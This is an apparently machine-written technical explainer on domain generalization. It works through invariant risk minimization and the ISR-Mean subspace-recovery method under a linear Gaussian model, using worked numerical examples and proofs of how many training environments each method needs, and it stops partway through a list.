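# Recovering Invariant Features from Class Means and Covariances: How Many Training Environments It Takes

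## The problem and the data model

Invariant-feature Subspace Recovery (ISR) is a method for domain generalization, the problem of training a classifier on labelled datasets from several settings so that it predicts well in a new one. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) proposed two versions in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*. ISR-Mean compares the average input of each class across the datasets, and ISR-Cov compares how the inputs of each class spread around that average. Both provably find the right classifier if the data follow a particular linear model and there are enough datasets.

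### Cows, camels and environments

The stock example in this field is a set of photographs of cows and camels, in which most of the cows were photographed on grass and most of the camels on sand. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) explain in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that a neural network can reach a low training error on such a set by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. Such a network then fails on an ordinary cow on a beach.

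Their example is a thought experiment, but Beery, Van Horn and Perona had already observed the problem in practice in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018). A commercial image tagger recognized cows on an alpine pasture with 0.99 confidence, but it missed cows by the sea or labelled them only as mammals. The three researchers also trained a classifier to distinguish 15 kinds of animal in pictures from wildlife cameras at ten locations, then tested it there and at nine other locations. The error was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but a gap remained, so scenery is probably not the only cause (lighting and camera type also change with location). Researchers are still working on the problem in large vision-language models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) is a benchmark for it, and *Partition-Aware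 Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) is about removing learned links between objects and their backgrounds.

Arjovsky and colleagues' remedy starts by keeping training data from different sources separate. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's. The link between grass and cows varies in strength, whereas a cow's shape is linked to the label "cow" equally strongly everywhere. Shuffling the two sets together, as is common practice, discards the evidence of this difference. An *environment* is a labelled training dataset drawn under one fixed set of conditions (a country, a camera, a hospital), and E is the number of environments. *Invariant features* are the properties whose distribution, given the label, is the same in every environment, and *spurious features* are those whose distribution,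 given the label, changes from one environment to the next.

Ordinary training makes no use of these distinctions. *Empirical risk minimization* (ERM) pools everything and picks the classifier f with the lowest average loss:

minimize over f: (1/E) Σ_e R^e(f), where R^e(f) is the expected loss of f in environment e.

That average doesn't penalize a classifier for relying on grass, as long as grass helps overall. Arjovsky and colleagues want to minimize the largest R^e(f) over all environments that could occur, including unsampled ones. The learner gets no data from the unsampled environments, labelled or unlabelled. In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) give the example of a diagnostic system trained on records from a few hospitals and then used at many others.

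A training set can have too few examples or too few environments, and more photographs from the same two countries fix only the first problem. Theorists therefore assume unlimited data in each environment and count only the environments. Chen and colleagues use *environment complexity* for the number of training environments a method needs to reach a classifier that uses only the invariant features. They expect real problems to have few environments and many more spurious dimensions than invariant ones, so an environment complexity that grows with the number of spurious dimensions is a drawback. It grows this way for invariant risk minimization (IRM), the training method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, and for ISR-Mean, while ISR-Cov can work with two environments.

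### The linear Gaussian model

Proving the ISR guarantees requires an exact model of how the data are generated. The proofs use the model from *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020), which generates an example in environment e in three steps.

1. The label y is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. The probability η is the same in every environment.
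2. Given the label, two sets of hidden features follow independent Gaussian distributions:
   - z_c ~ N(y μ_c, σ_c² I), with d_c dimensions (invariant)
   - z_s ~ N(y μ_e, σ_e² I), with d_s dimensions (spurious)
3. A fixed matrix mixes them into the observed input: x = A z_c + B z_s = R z, where R = [A, B] and z stacks z_c on top of z_s.

The covariance σ² I means that the variance is σ² in every direction and the coordinates are uncorrelated. Only the *spurious mean* μ_e and the *spurious variance* σ_e² depend on the environment e. The *mixing matrix* R is d × d, with d = d_c + d_s, and invertible, so mixing loses no information. The learner sees x, y and e, but never z or R. In the photograph example, z_c would be the animal's shape, z_s the colour of the ground, and each coordinate of x would mix the two.

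Rosenfeld and colleagues write z_e and d_e for the spurious features and deliberately avoid the word "spurious", because in their model the label produces these features. The correlation is therefore real within any one environment, though it is unstable across environments. Wang and colleagues do use "spurious", and the term has persisted.

Rosenfeld and colleagues say they gave the two classes opposite means, +μ and −μ, only to simplify the calculations. But Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023) show in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* that this symmetry increases the number of environments ISR needs. Assuming that the spurious features form round clouds is more restrictive, and Chen and colleagues allow much more general covariances. Linear mixing is the strongest assumption, since pixels are not a linear function of features like cow shape and grass.

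Both ISR procedures work from the mean and covariance of x within one class, and these follow in a few lines. Expectations pass through a linear map, so

E[x | y, e] = A E[z_c | y] + B E[z_s | y, e] = y (A μ_c + B μ_e).

For the covariance, the general rule is Cov(Mz) = M Cov(z) Mᵀ. Given the label, z_c and z_s are independent, so the cross terms between them are zero, and what remains is

Cov[x | y, e] = σ_c² A Aᵀ + σ_e² B Bᵀ.

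In each formula, the first term is the same in every environment and the second varies with e. The varying term always passes through B, whether it comes from a mean or a variance, and ISR exploits this. Changing the label's sign flips the sign of the mean and leaves the covariance unchanged, so the positive class alone contains all the information in the model. Wang and colleagues use only that class to find the invariant features.

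### A small example with three environments

Take one invariant feature and two spurious ones, s_1 and s_2, so that d_c = 1, d_s = 2 and d = 3. Let the input be

x = (z_c, z_c + s_1, s_2),

which means that A is the column (1, 1, 0) and B has the columns (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The mixing is invertible: z_c = x_1, s_1 = x_2 − x_1, s_2 = x_3. Set μ_c = 1, all variances to 1 and η = 1/2, and let the spurious means in the three training environments be (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0).

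The positive-class mean of x is then (1, 1, 0) plus the spurious mean in the last two coordinates, which gives (1, 3, 0), (1, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 0) in the three environments. The class covariance is A Aᵀ + B Bᵀ, with rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1). It is the same in every environment because the spurious variances are the same, so in this version of the example only the means give information about what is spurious.

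### The optimal invariant predictor

Suppose that someone handed over z_c. Bayes' rule then gives the best possible classifier on it. The log-odds of y = +1 are the prior log-odds plus the log-ratio of two Gaussian densities:

log η/(1−η) + (‖z_c + μ_c‖² − ‖z_c − μ_c‖²) / (2σ_c²) = log η/(1−η) + (2μ_c/σ_c²) · z_c.

The squares cancel, so the result is linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues define the *optimal invariant predictor* as the one that recovers all of z_c and then applies the weights 2μ_c/σ_c² and the intercept log η/(1−η). They require all of z_c because a predictor that ignores its input is also invariant but useless. Nothing in the formula depends on e, so the predictor has the same error in every environment, seen or unseen.

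It is also less accurate than the best classifier for any training environment with a non-zero spurious mean. The same calculation on z_s adds a term (2μ_e/σ_e²) · z_s to the log-odds in environment e, and omitting that term lowers accuracy, sometimes by a lot. In a simulation by Rosenfeld and colleagues with three invariant and six spurious dimensions, the invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy and the spurious ones 99.8% on test data from the training distribution. Any method that selects features by training performance alone will pick the spurious ones.

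In the small example, the optimal invariant predictor scores an input as 2x_1, so it predicts +1 when x_1 is positive. With balanced labels its accuracy is F(‖μ_c‖/σ_c), where F is the standard normal distribution function; here that is F(1) = 84.1%. ERM with squared loss, fitted to the pooled data, weights z_c, s_1 and s_2 in the proportion 13 : 6 : 6, so it predicts the sign of 7x_1 + 6x_2 + 6x_3. The last two rows of the table are unseen test environments.

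| Environment | Spurious mean | Positive-class mean of x | Optimal invariant predictor | Pooled ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | (2, 0) | (1, 3, 0) | 84.1% | 94.6% |
| Training 2 | (0, 2) | (1, 1, 2) | 84.1% | 94.6% |
| Training 3 | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 84.1% | 79.9% |
| Test, first mean reversed | (−2, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | 84.1% | 52.6% |
| Test, both features reversed | (−2, −2) | (1, −1, −2) | 84.1% | 23.9% |

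Averaged over the training environments, ERM is 89.7% accurate and the invariant predictor 84.1%. ERM's accuracy falls to barely above 50% when one spurious correlation reverses, and far below 50% when both do. Chen and colleagues deliberately use reversed means as the hard case, pairing each training environment with a test environment whose spurious mean has the opposite sign. The reversal can be of any size, and if a linear classifier puts any weight on z_s, some spurious mean will drive its accuracy in the balanced case arbitrarily close to zero. The invariant predictor has the highest worst-case accuracy across environments. If the new environments will resemble the training ones, worst-case accuracy is the wrong goal, and Rosenfeld and colleagues say that ERM already does reasonably well in that setting.

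### Null spaces, affine spans and eigenvalues

Nobody hands over z_c, of course. A linear classifier on x is a weight vector v with an intercept, and substituting the mixing equation gives

v · x = (Aᵀv) · z_c + (Bᵀv) · z_s.

The classifier is free of spurious features exactly when Bᵀv = 0. The weight vectors that satisfy this condition form the *null space* of Bᵀ, the set of vectors it maps to zero. Because R is invertible, B has d_s independent columns, so this null space has d − d_s = d_c dimensions, exactly enough to recover all of z_c. "Subspace recovery" means finding this null space without knowing B. An ordinary classifier fitted to the data's d_c coordinates in this subspace is then the optimal invariant predictor, whichever basis is used.

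In the example, the null space of Bᵀ consists of the multiples of (1, 0, 0), whose inner products with the input depend only on x_1. This direction differs from A = (1, 1, 0), the direction in which the input moves when z_c changes. The second coordinate changes with z_c but also depends on s_1, so an invariant classifier can't use it.

The evidence about B comes from how class statistics differ between environments, and two more notions describe these differences. The *affine span* of a set of points is the smallest flat set that contains them. For two points it is the line through them, and for three points not on one line it is a plane. Unlike the linear span, it need not pass through the origin. Its directions are those in which the points differ, and they don't depend on any offset the points share.

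*Eigenvalues* measure those differences. The covariance matrix of a set of points describes how they vary around their average. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each one's eigenvalue is the variance of the points along it. If an eigenvalue is zero, the points do not differ in that direction. The eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero span the covariance matrix's null space.

The spurious means of the first two environments are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and their affine span is a line. Their covariance matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with eigenvalue 2 along (1, −1) and eigenvalue 0 along (1, 1). The sum s_1 + s_2 therefore has mean 2 in both environments, and anyone comparing only class means would mistake it for an invariant feature. The third environment has mean (0, 0), and with it the three means span the plane. The eigenvalues become 4/3 and 4/9, both positive, so no nonzero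 linear combination of s_1 and s_2 has the same mean in all three environments.

A third environment doesn't always do this. Had its spurious mean been (1, 1), halfway between the other two, all three points would lie on the same line and the zero eigenvalue would remain. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, argue that the number of environments matters less than their diversity. Their analysis of shifts like these focuses on the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the differences between the spurious means. This matrix is the covariance matrix above multiplied by E². A large gap between environments in one coordinate is not enough, because the environments can still be almost identical in some other spurious direction.

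## Why invariant risk minimization needs d_s + 1 environments

If we compare class means in only the first two environments of the small example, the sum s_1 + s_2 wrongly appears to be an invariant feature. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) has the same problem, although it doesn't compare class means. Wang and colleagues use IRM as the baseline for both ISR procedures, so why IRM fails with few environments matters for judging them.

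### The objective and its penalty

IRM splits a predictor into a featurizer Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w on top of those features. Arjovsky and colleagues look for a featurizer on which a single w is the best classifier in every training environment:

minimize over Φ and w: Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ), subject to: for every training environment e, no other classifier on Φ has a lower loss than w.

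In the cow photographs, the best weight on grass differs between the two countries, so the constraint excludes grass. The best weight on the animal's shape is the same in both. IRM's notion of invariance differs from ISR's in that IRM requires the label, given the features, to behave the same in every environment, while ISR requires this of the features, given the label.

Checking the constraint requires solving one optimization problem per environment inside another. For practical use, Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix w at the number 1, let Φ be the whole predictor, and minimize

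Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w R^e(w·Φ) at w = 1‖² ].

They call this version IRMv1. The gradient measures how fast the loss in environment e changes when all outputs are multiplied by a number close to 1. If it is zero in every environment, no rescaling of the outputs lowers the loss in any of them. The constant λ sets the weight of invariance relative to training loss, and the constrained problem corresponds to letting λ grow without limit.

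Arjovsky and colleagues prove that fixing w loses no generality for linear predictors. A linear predictor meets the original constraint, for some choice of Φ and w, exactly when rescaling its output would not lower its risk in any environment. This condition gives one equation per environment, and the number of equations determines how many environments IRM needs.

In the Gaussian model the equation is short. Any linear score on x has the form a · z_c + b · z_s. Given the label, it is Gaussian with mean y(a · μ_c + b · μ_e) and variance σ_c²‖a‖² + σ_e²‖b‖². With balanced classes, the best multiplier for such a score is twice the mean (for y = +1) divided by the variance. Setting the multiplier to 1 and rearranging gives the *IRM equation*:

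2a · μ_c − σ_c²‖a‖² = σ_e²‖b‖² − 2b · μ_e, for every training environment e.

The left side doesn't depend on e. The optimal invariant predictor has a = 2μ_c/σ_c² and b = 0, which makes both sides zero. IRM fails if some nonzero b also satisfies the equation in all training environments and gives a lower training loss.

### With d_s environments or fewer

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this happens whenever E ≤ d_s and the spurious means are linearly independent. They construct a linear featurizer that meets the constraint and keeps all the invariant features along with d_s + 1 − E spurious directions. The resulting predictor has strictly lower training loss and a strictly lower error rate than the optimal invariant predictor, so the minimizer of the IRM objective relies on spurious features.

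1. Find a unit vector p such that p · μ_e = m σ_e² in every environment, with the same number m each time. These are E linear equations in d_s unknowns, so linearly independent means guarantee a solution. If there are several, take the one with the largest m.
2. Keep z_c and the single number p · z_s. Given the label, that number is Gaussian with mean y m σ_e² and variance σ_e².
3. Compute its best weight, which is twice the mean divided by the variance. The σ_e² cancels, and the answer is 2m in every environment.
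4. If E < d_s, also keep the d_s − E directions perpendicular to all the spurious means. Both classes have mean zero there, so the best weight is zero everywhere and the constraint still holds.

The mean and variance of p · z_s can both change between environments, but IRM compares only their ratio, and p is the direction along which that ratio stays fixed. The resulting classifier is the best one for its features in each environment, and the invariant predictor uses only some of those features, so the classifier has a lower loss than the invariant predictor. Of the d_s + 1 − E spurious directions, only p influences the predictions.

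In the first two environments of the small example, all variances are 1, so p only needs to have the same inner product with (2, 0) and (0, 2). That gives p = (1, 1)/√2 and m = √2, or a weight of 2 on s_1 + s_2. The invariant feature also gets weight 2, so the classifier predicts the sign of z_c + s_1 + s_2, which in terms of the input is x_2 + x_3. For the positive class, this sum has mean 3 and variance 3 in both environments, so the accuracy is F(√3) = 95.8%. In a new environment with spurious mean (−2, −2), the mean of the sum is −3 and the accuracy is 4.2%.

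| Environment | Spurious mean | Invariant predictor (x_1) | IRM solution (x_2 + x_3) | Spurious features only (s_1 + s_2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | (2, 0) | 84.1% | 95.8% | 92.1% |
| Training 2 | (0, 2) | 84.1% | 95.8% | 92.1% |
| New | (0, 0) | 84.1% | 71.8% | 50.0% |
| New | (−2, −2) | 84.1% | 4.2% | 0.2% |

ERM on the pooled data from these two environments also gives x_2 + x_3, so the invariance constraint makes no difference here. It would make a difference if the training set also included the environment with spurious mean (0, 0), where the best weight on s_1 + s_2 is 0 instead of 2 and the IRM equation fails.

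The classifier in the last column ignores the invariant features. It also meets the IRM constraint, with weight 2 on s_1 + s_2 in both training environments, and it is more accurate in training than the invariant predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that such a classifier has lower error than the invariant predictor in every environment where σ_e m exceeds ‖μ_c‖/σ_c, given a minor condition on class balance. Here σ_e m is √2 and ‖μ_c‖/σ_c is 1. In their toy calculations, the inequality held until the number of environments reached roughly d_s − d_c.

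Some later objectives replace IRM's constraint with a penalty on differences in loss between environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to these objectives too. The example suggests why, since x_2 + x_3 has the same loss in both training environments.

Invariant risk minimization can also fail when the spurious clouds aren't round. Chen and colleagues let each environment have its own, largely arbitrary, spurious covariance matrix and still find a purely spurious solution when E ≤ d_s. In their proof, each environment's constraint is an ellipsoid in the d_s-dimensional space of spurious weights, and all the ellipsoids pass through the origin. A result from differential topology implies that they almost always meet in an even number of points, so there must be another besides the origin.

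### With more than d_s environments

The other half of Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem is the good news for IRM. If E > d_s, every linear featurizer that meets the constraint drops the spurious features completely, unless its classifier is zero. The theorem comes with two conditions on the environments:

- *Means.* No spurious mean is an affine combination of the others, that is, a weighted sum with weights adding up to 1.
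- *Variances.* Write μ_e as a weighted sum of the other means, with weights α_i, and compute (σ_e² − Σ α_i σ_i²)/(1 − Σ α_i). This ratio must differ between at least two environments.

They describe both conditions as mild. Wang and colleagues count the condition on variances as a real requirement of IRM and list its absence as an advantage of ISR-Mean.

Equal variances give a simple test of that reading. If every σ_e² equals σ², the ratio is σ² in every environment, so the condition on variances always fails. The term σ²‖b‖² in the IRM equation is also constant, so b · μ_e must be the same in every environment, which means b is perpendicular to all differences between spurious means. With d_s + 1 means that satisfy the condition on means, those differences span the whole spurious space, so b = 0. IRM therefore succeeds without the condition on variances. The small example with all three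 environments is such a case.

Unequal variances are the harder case. Suppose b is not zero and divide the IRM equation by ‖b‖². It then reads

σ_e² = (2b/‖b‖²) · μ_e + constant.

A spurious solution therefore needs the spurious variance to be an affine function of the spurious mean across the training environments. With d_s + 1 environments such a function always exists, just as some line passes through any two points. If the variances are equal the function is flat, which no nonzero b can produce. If they differ it has a slope, and the slope determines a spurious b. (The constant must also be small enough for the left side of the IRM equation to match it.)

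Suppose there is one invariant feature with μ_c = σ_c = 1 and one spurious feature, whose mean and variance are 2 and 1 in the first environment and 2.5 and 2 in the second. The score 3z_c + z_s has mean 5 and variance 10 in the first environment, and mean 5.5 and variance 11 in the second, so its best multiplier is 1 in both. Its training accuracy is 94.3% and 95.1%, against 84.1% for the invariant predictor, and IRM selects it even though E = d_s + 1. If the first environment's spurious mean flips to −2, the score's accuracy there falls to 62.4%. Nearby means and variances have a nearby solution, so the example does not depend on these exact numbers.

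The theorem's condition on variances can never hold with exactly d_s + 1 environments, so in practice it doesn't rule this case out for IRM. With that many environments, the means satisfy only one linear relation, which gives the same ratio for every environment. With d_s + 2 environments, the variances generally stop being an affine function of the means, and the spurious solution disappears. Some mean is then always an affine combination of the others, so the condition on means has to be limited to d_s + 1 of them. Wang and colleagues are right that IRM is sensitive to the variances, but d_s + 1 environments are enough when the spurious variances are equal, and one more is generally necessary when they differ.

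All of this assumes that someone can find the minimum, which is far from certain. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' simulation with three invariant and six spurious dimensions, the spurious features were far more accurate than the invariant ones on data like the training data, so IRM had a strong incentive to use them. The researchers trained IRM five times, each time with new environments, and tested it on further environments drawn in the same way, first unchanged and then with the spurious means reversed. With up to six training environments, IRM behaved much like ERM, which did well without the reversal and failed badly with it. With more than six, IRM's accuracy under reversal jumped to near that of the invariant predictor.

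The optimization was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned λ and the learning rate carefully. Occasionally a run found the invariant solution with only six environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that the spurious solution at six is a single point, which makes it hard for the optimizer to find. The optimizer could also be missing an isolated spurious solution at seven, so the jump in this simulation doesn't show that seven environments are always enough.

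### Other counts and other objectives

An earlier theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues, for regression, requires about d − r + d/r environments, where d is the input dimension and r is the rank of the featurizer (the number of independent features it outputs). For a featurizer that outputs exactly the invariant features, this is 5 environments instead of 3 in the small example, and 9 instead of 7 in the simulation. The theorem doesn't assume Gaussian data. But as Rosenfeld and colleagues point out, it doesn't establish which rank optimizing the IRM objective will produce, and it contains no lower bound.

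Arjovsky and colleagues call this count pessimistic and report that two environments were often enough in their experiments. In one simulation with ten spurious dimensions and three environments, IRM's weights were much closer to the correct ones than ERM's. This is encouraging, but even a small weight left on spurious features can cause large errors in a new environment.

The problem with d_s + 1 environments also occurs outside the Gaussian model. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, analyse a regression problem with one invariant feature, one spurious feature and two environments. The IRMv1 constraints are two ellipses that meet at four points: the invariant solution, the zero predictor, and two solutions that use the spurious feature. One of the spurious solutions has a lower training loss than the invariant solution. When Huh and Baidya ran gradient descent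 from various starting points, most runs did not reach the invariant solution.

Their alternative is MRI ("mirror reflected IRM"). Its practical version requires the average of output times label, E_e[oy], to be the same in every environment. For a linear output o = a · z_c + b · z_s, the invariant part contributes the same amount everywhere, so b · E_e[z_s y] must be constant across environments. If E > d_s and the vectors E_e[z_s y] are in general position, b must be zero. The proof is short and assumes neither Gaussian features nor binary labels.

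In the Gaussian model E_e[z_s y] equals μ_e, so MRI always puts the same constraint on b as IRM does when the variances are equal. The constraint is also linear in the weights, so there is one optimum and no bad starting points. However, MRI assumes that the label frequencies and the distribution of the invariant features are the same in every environment, whereas IRM in principle needs only a stable relation between the invariant features and the label. On Beery and colleagues' wildlife-camera photographs, neither method improved much on ERM. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that IRM can fail with nonlinear featurizers even when E > d_s.

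MRI needs d_s + 1 environments, the number IRM needs at best, but some methods need fewer. The lower bound for IRM concerns which predictors do best on its objective, and other methods can extract more from the same data. Chen and colleagues' method needs a number of environments proportional to log d_s, in a model where each spurious covariance matrix has a random component. In each round, it takes a fresh group of environments and keeps the largest set of directions along which the class-conditional second moments match, which at least halves the remaining spurious dimensions with high probability. ISR-Cov needs only two environments in Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, provided that the spurious variances differ between the two.

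That proviso is essential. In the small example with two environments, every variance is 1, and a different model would produce exactly the same data. In that model, (s_1 + s_2)/√2 is the invariant feature and z_c is a spurious feature that happens not to change between the two environments. Even with unlimited data and the knowledge that d_c = 1, a learner can't tell the two models apart, and the optimal invariant predictor for one is wrong for the other. So when the variances are all equal, no method can succeed with fewer than d_s + 1 environments.

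## ISR-Mean: recovery from class means

ISR-Mean chooses its features before training any classifier, whereas invariant risk minimization searches for a classifier that is optimal in every environment. ISR-Mean averages the positive-class inputs in each environment, discards the directions in which these averages differ, and trains an ordinary classifier on the rest. In the linear Gaussian model, d_s + 1 environments are enough, whatever the spurious variances are.

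### The procedure

ISR-Mean needs labelled inputs from E environments and the number of invariant features, d_c. The steps below follow the algorithm of Wang and colleagues, with centring written out as a separate step.

1. In each environment e, average all inputs with label +1. Call the result x̄_e.
2. Compute the average x̄ of these E class means and subtract it from each of them.
3. Form the d × d covariance matrix of the class means, C = (1/E) Σ_e (x̄_e − x̄)(x̄_e − x̄)ᵀ, and compute its eigenvectors and eigenvalues.
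4. Keep the d_c eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues and stack them as the rows of a matrix P′.
5. Replace every training input x, from both classes and all environments, by P′x, and fit a linear classifier to the result by ERM with the logistic loss.

Steps 2 and 3 are principal component analysis (PCA), which people normally use to find the directions in which data vary most. ISR-Mean uses it to find the directions with no variation. The data points here are class means, one per environment, so there may be only three of them even if the training set contains a million photographs. With unlimited data the smallest eigenvalues are exactly zero, but in practice estimation noise keeps them slightly above zero, so Step 4 selects the smallest ones.

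### Theorem 1 and its proof

Wang and colleagues' Theorem 1 assumes E > d_s, unlimited data in each environment, an invertible mixing matrix and a condition on the spurious means discussed below. Under these assumptions, they prove that C has exactly d_c zero eigenvalues, that the corresponding eigenvectors recover all of z_c and nothing of z_s, and that the classifier from step 5 is the optimal invariant predictor.

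1. With unlimited data, x̄_e equals the expected value A μ_c + B μ_e. Write μ̄ for the average of the spurious means. The average of the class means is then A μ_c + B μ̄, and subtracting it leaves x̄_e − x̄ = B(μ_e − μ̄). The invariant part A μ_c is the same in every environment, so it cancels.
2. Putting this into the formula for C gives C = B S Bᵀ, where S = (1/E) Σ_e (μ_e − μ̄)(μ_e − μ̄)ᵀ is the covariance matrix of the spurious means. S has size d_s × d_s.
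3. The E vectors μ_e − μ̄ add up to zero, so at most E − 1 of them are linearly independent. They also have only d_s coordinates. The rank of S is therefore at most min(d_s, E − 1), and it equals this number unless the means happen to lie in a special arrangement. If E > d_s, the rank is d_s, so S is invertible and uᵀSu is positive for every nonzero u.
4. Suppose v is a direction with eigenvalue zero, so that Cv = 0. Then 0 = vᵀCv = (Bᵀv)ᵀ S (Bᵀv), and step 3 forces Bᵀv = 0. Conversely, Bᵀv = 0 implies Cv = 0. The zero-eigenvalue directions are thus exactly the vectors orthogonal to every column of B. These vectors form the null space of Bᵀ, which has d_c dimensions. All other eigenvalues are positive, because a covariance matrix has no negative ones.
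5. The rows of P′ are such vectors, so P′B = 0 and P′x = P′A z_c. The matrix P′A is square and invertible: P′R = [P′A, 0] has rank d_c, because P′ has d_c independent rows and R is invertible. So P′x contains exactly the information in z_c, in different coordinates.
6. The log-odds of the label are linear in z_c and therefore linear in P′x, with the same coefficients in every environment. The logistic loss is lowest when the classifier's score equals the true log-odds, so ERM on the pooled data finds the optimal invariant predictor.

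For the last step, Wang and colleagues use a lemma by Rosenfeld and colleagues that gives the optimal weights for any linear features of Gaussian data like these.

The paper's printed proof contains two harmless slips. It describes C as positive-definite, which would rule out the zero eigenvalues that the method relies on; the positive-definite matrix is S. It also gives the rank of the class means before centring as d_s, but the rank is d_s + 1 as long as μ_c isn't zero. Centring is needed to remove the extra dimension. In the small example the three class means are linearly independent, so without centring (step 2) no eigenvalue would be zero and the method would fail.

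Steps 1 to 5 require linear mixing and a fixed class mean for z_c, but they do not require Gaussian data or independence of z_c and z_s given the label. The Gaussian assumption matters only in step 6, where it makes the log-odds linear. The spurious variances do not appear in the proof.

### The example with three environments

The positive-class means in the small example are (1, 3, 0), (1, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 0), and their average is (1, 5/3, 2/3). Centring gives

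(0, 4/3, −2/3), (0, −2/3, 4/3) and (0, −2/3, −2/3).

The first coordinate is now zero everywhere, since the invariant feature has cancelled. The covariance matrix C has rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 8/9, −4/9) and (0, −4/9, 8/9). Its eigenvalues are

- 0, along (1, 0, 0)
- 4/9, along (0, 1, 1)
- 4/3, along (0, 1, −1)

With d_c = 1, the procedure keeps (1, 0, 0), so P′x = x_1 = z_c. Logistic regression on x_1 then gives a weight of 2 and an intercept of 0, which is the optimal invariant predictor.

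In pictures, the three class means lie on the plane x_1 = 1. Changes in the spurious means move the class mean around within this plane and never off it, and the recovered direction is the one perpendicular to the plane. (Wang and colleagues call it the "tangent" subspace, but a tangent direction would lie in the plane.)

The recovered directions span the same space as the first d_c rows of R⁻¹. This is also the span of the columns of A only if those columns are orthogonal to the columns of B. That condition fails in the example, so the recovered direction is not A = (1, 1, 0), the direction in which the input moves when z_c changes. The inner product of x with A is x_1 + x_2 = 2z_c + s_1, which contains the spurious feature s_1. A classifier based on this inner product is 96.3% accurate in the first training environment but at chance when the first spurious mean is −2.

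The class means don't determine A. If A were (1, 0, 0) and the spurious means were (3, 0), (1, 2) and (1, 0), the three class means would be unchanged. The recovered direction would also be unchanged, which is why ISR-Mean doesn't need A.

Stationary subspace analysis, an older technique for time series, has the same structure. It cuts a series into stretches and looks for a projection P under which the mean and covariance are the same in every stretch. According to *Algebraic Geometric Comparison of Probability Distributions* (2011), the right P eliminates all contributions from the changing sources, which is the condition P′B = 0 in different notation. The changing sources are harder to recover because, as *Two Projection Pursuit Algorithms for Machine Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2011) points out, a projection onto them can include any amount of the stationary sources. Similarly,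 ISR-Mean can isolate z_c, but the directions it discards don't isolate z_s. In the example it discards x_2 = z_c + s_1, which loses no information about z_c because x_1 already contains z_c.

### What the spurious means have to satisfy

Wang and colleagues (2022) assume, like Rosenfeld and colleagues, that no spurious mean is an affine combination of the others. The 2023 version calls this condition *affine independence*. At most d_s + 1 points in a d_s-dimensional space can be affinely independent. Read literally, the theorem therefore covers only E = d_s + 1, and its guarantee would no longer hold with one more environment.

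An additional environment can't undo a successful recovery. Step 3 of the proof needs S to have rank d_s, which only requires the spurious means to affinely span the d_s-dimensional space, and adding an environment can never shrink their affine span. Wang and colleagues evidently rely on this, since their simulations with five spurious dimensions use up to ten environments.

The table shows both conditions on variants of the small example. The invariant direction (1, 0, 0) has eigenvalue zero in every variant, so we only need to check whether any spurious direction does too.

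| Spurious means in training | Affinely independent? | Span the plane? | Eigenvalues of C | Spurious combination with eigenvalue zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), (0, 2) | yes | no | 0, 0, 2 | s_1 + s_2 |
| (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) | no | no | 0, 0, 4/3 | s_1 + s_2 |
| (2, 0), (0, 2), (0, 0) | yes | yes | 0, 4/9, 4/3 | none |
| (2, 0), (0, 2), (0, 0), (1, 1) | no | yes | 0, 3/8, 1 | none |

Recovery succeeds in the two rows where the means span the plane, and affine independence doesn't predict it.

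ISR-Mean requires no condition on the spurious variances, which is an advantage over IRM. In the earlier case where IRM selects a spurious score even with d_s + 1 = 2 environments, the spurious means are 2 and 2.5. If the input is x = (z_c, z_s), the class means are (1, 2) and (1, 2.5). Their covariance matrix has eigenvalue 0 along (1, 0) and 1/16 along (0, 1), so ISR-Mean keeps z_c and drops z_s. Wang and colleagues describe the environment complexity of ISR-Mean as matching that of IRM, but when the spurious variances differ, ISR-Mean generally needs one fewer environment.

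The eigenvalue of 1/16 is small because the two spurious means are close together. With unlimited data, any positive eigenvalue is enough for recovery, but with real data, noise can make one this small hard to distinguish from zero.

### Spurious directions that survive

If E ≤ d_s, C has rank at most E − 1, so its zero-eigenvalue space has at least d − (E − 1) dimensions, d_s + 1 − E more than it should. The extra directions correspond to combinations b · z_s whose mean b · μ_e happens to be the same in every training environment.

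With only the first two environments of the example, the centred means are (0, 1, −1) and (0, −1, 1). C has eigenvalue 2 along (0, 1, −1) and eigenvalue 0 on a plane that contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The inner product of x with (0, 1, 1) is z_c + s_1 + s_2, whose positive-class mean is 3 in both environments, so judged by class means alone it is as invariant as z_c.

Many environments do not help if their spurious means all lie on a line or plane that doesn't fill the space. In the second row of the table, the three environments have means (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) for (s_1, s_2), which lie on a line. Checking one feature at a time would miss this, because the means of s_1 and s_2 both vary across environments.

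Such arrangements can arise naturally. Suppose that countries differ only in what share of their cow photographs show grass, with the rest showing sand. The average background of a cow photograph is then a weighted average of a grass background and a sand background, so for every country it lies on the line between those two points. Even with photographs from fifty countries, the matrix C would have rank one. If the background has twenty dimensions, nineteen spurious directions remain.

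The harm from a surviving direction depends on the new environment. Suppose b · μ_e equals the same number c in all training environments.

- If c = 0, the two classes have the same mean along b, so the direction says nothing about the label and ERM gives it a weight of zero.
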